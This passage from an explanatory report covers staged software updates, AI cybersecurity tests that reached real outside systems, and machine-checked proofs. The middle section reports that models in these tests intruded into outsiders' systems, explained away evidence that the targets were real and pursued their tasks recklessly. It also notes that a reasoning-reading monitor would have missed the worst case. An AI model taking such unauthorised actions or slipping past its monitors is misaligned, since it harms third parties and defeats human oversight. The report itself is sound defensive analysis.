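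2. It sends the update to one customer machine in 1,000 and waits half an hour.
3. If those machines are healthy, it moves to one in 100, then one in ten, then all of them, with a pause after each step.
4. If too many machines fail at any step, the release stops without waiting for a person.

With this schedule, the faulty update should have crashed only the supplier's own computers. Even if it had not crashed those, it would have crashed about 8,500 customer machines instead of 8.5 million.

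The release system has to treat a missing report as a failure, because a crashed computer can't report the crash. The early groups also need to include the same variety of machines as the later ones. Even then, staging catches only faults that appear quickly. An update that made the software miss a certain kind of attack wouldn't crash any machines, so it would pass every stage unless the supplier also ran a test attack on some of them.

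Releasing updates in stages means the last customers wait an hour or two for protection against a new attack. CrowdStrike accepted that delay after the outage, adding stages for these updates and letting customers control when they receive them. A company can also introduce an AI agent in stages, letting it disconnect laptops in one department before allowing it to do so in the others.

### Tests that reached real systems

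Developers give AI agents exercises on practice networks to measure how well they can break into computers. In 2026 some of these agents entered real systems belonging to outsiders. In July, Anthropic described three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, added a fourth and examined what had gone wrong.

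All four exercises came from the same outside partner. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had left the models connected. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Anthropic discovered the intrusions only afterwards, by searching its records. The first search, of about 141,000 records, missed the fourth case, which dated from January and was discovered in August. A wider search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

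An operator who plans to leave an agent unattended should therefore test its isolation instead of assuming it. A program inside the test network can try to reach an outside address every minute and halt the exercise if it succeeds. The agent also needs a way to stop. In some of the cases the model tried to abandon the task, and in one it failed to do so and continued into outside systems.

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mostly to the faulty set-up, since the models had written that they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and that they pursued their tasks recklessly. It acknowledged relying too heavily on what a model said about its own beliefs.

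The same problem affected one of the monitors that Anthropic tested on the records. This monitor reads a model's reasoning after the event, and it would have missed the most serious case because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. For a security team, the safest control is one that the agent's reasoning can't influence, such as a firewall that refuses every outside connection.

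These findings come from a company assessing its own models, though it has given the evaluation group METR access to investigate independently. The models also ran without their usual safeguards and had been told to attack something, so an agent that triages alerts is less likely to behave this way.

Such an incident can happen without a faulty set-up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given a model internet access in a test that led to unauthorised actions. AISI paused its riskiest tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it resumed most of its testing after restricting internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reconsidering how it designs the tests. Monitoring agents may not get easier, since AISI's *How AI systems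 are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible are weakening.

### Proofs that a machine can check

AI often creates more work for the people who check its output. According to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026), Claude Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible security flaws in open-source software by May 2026. One person working full time would need almost six years to check them all at half an hour each. Mathematical proofs can spare people some of this work, because a computer can check the proofs.

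A *proof checker* accepts a proof only if every step follows logically from the stated assumptions. Suppose a program reads one value from a list of 20, numbered 0 to 19, and someone wants to prove that it never reads past the end.

1. The program takes a whole number from the user and keeps the remainder after dividing it by 20.
2. The remainder of a non-negative whole number divided by 20 is always between 0 and 19.
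3. The program reads the value with that number, so it always reads one of the 20.

If the user could enter a negative number, step 2 would not apply, because some programming languages give a negative remainder for negative numbers. The checker would reject the proof until somebody ruled that case out. A proof like this that covered every update the software could receive would have excluded the error behind the CrowdStrike outage.

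Tests can try only some inputs, whereas a proof covers every input that its assumptions allow.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). Anthropic did the work with the company Theorem. Programmers already had tests that fed these libraries random inputs to see whether they crashed. Claude turned the tests into general statements and proved them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that, for any input under 64 megabytes, each of 239 test programs finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

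The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Nobody needs to read them, because if an AI writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the AI has to try again (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*). So people can use the result without trusting the AI that produced it.

People do have to trust the proof checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean, a widely used checker, that made it appear to accept a bogus proof of a famous theorem. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, and the library proofs used a different checker, Rocq. A checker is far smaller than the proofs it checks, so experts can examine it closely, and fixing a bug in it protects everyone who uses it.

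The checker doesn't verify that the proof is about the right thing. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells verification, divide this problem into two parts, one of which is whether the mathematical model matches the real program. Claude's proofs concern compiled programs that do one thing at a time, on a simplified model of the Linux operating system and a RISC-V processor. Most office laptops have other processors, and a program that does several things at once can fail in ways that the model leaves out. Verification can also cover only certain parts of a system. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) discusses a bug in one such system.

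The other part is whether the stated property is what people want. A login program that accepts every password never crashes, so it would pass a proof of that property. Tolmach and Klaus describe a subtler failure, in which researchers gave an AI a deliberately false statement to translate into Lean: if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The correct answer is 45, because 3^(*x*+2) is nine times 3^*x*. The AI added a condition that *x* is a whole number, but no whole number makes 3^*x* equal 5. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the added condition made the false statement provable.

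Such mistakes are common when an AI writes the statement as well as the proof. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an agent's translations were valid Lean, but only 60.5% kept the original meaning. In another, AI reviewers missed a quarter of the faulty statements. A person who understands the program should therefore read the stated property, which is usually far shorter than the proof. She can also test it by asking for one realistic case that satisfies all the assumptions, which would have exposed the impossible *x*, or by putting a known bug into the program and checking whether the proof still succeeds.

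The limits on a security agent are often simple enough to state exactly. A company could prove that its containment software never disconnects a machine on a protected list, whatever commands the agent sends, though its staff would still have to put the right machines on the list. No proof can show that a login at 3 a.m. belongs to an intruder, because that depends on who was at the keyboard.
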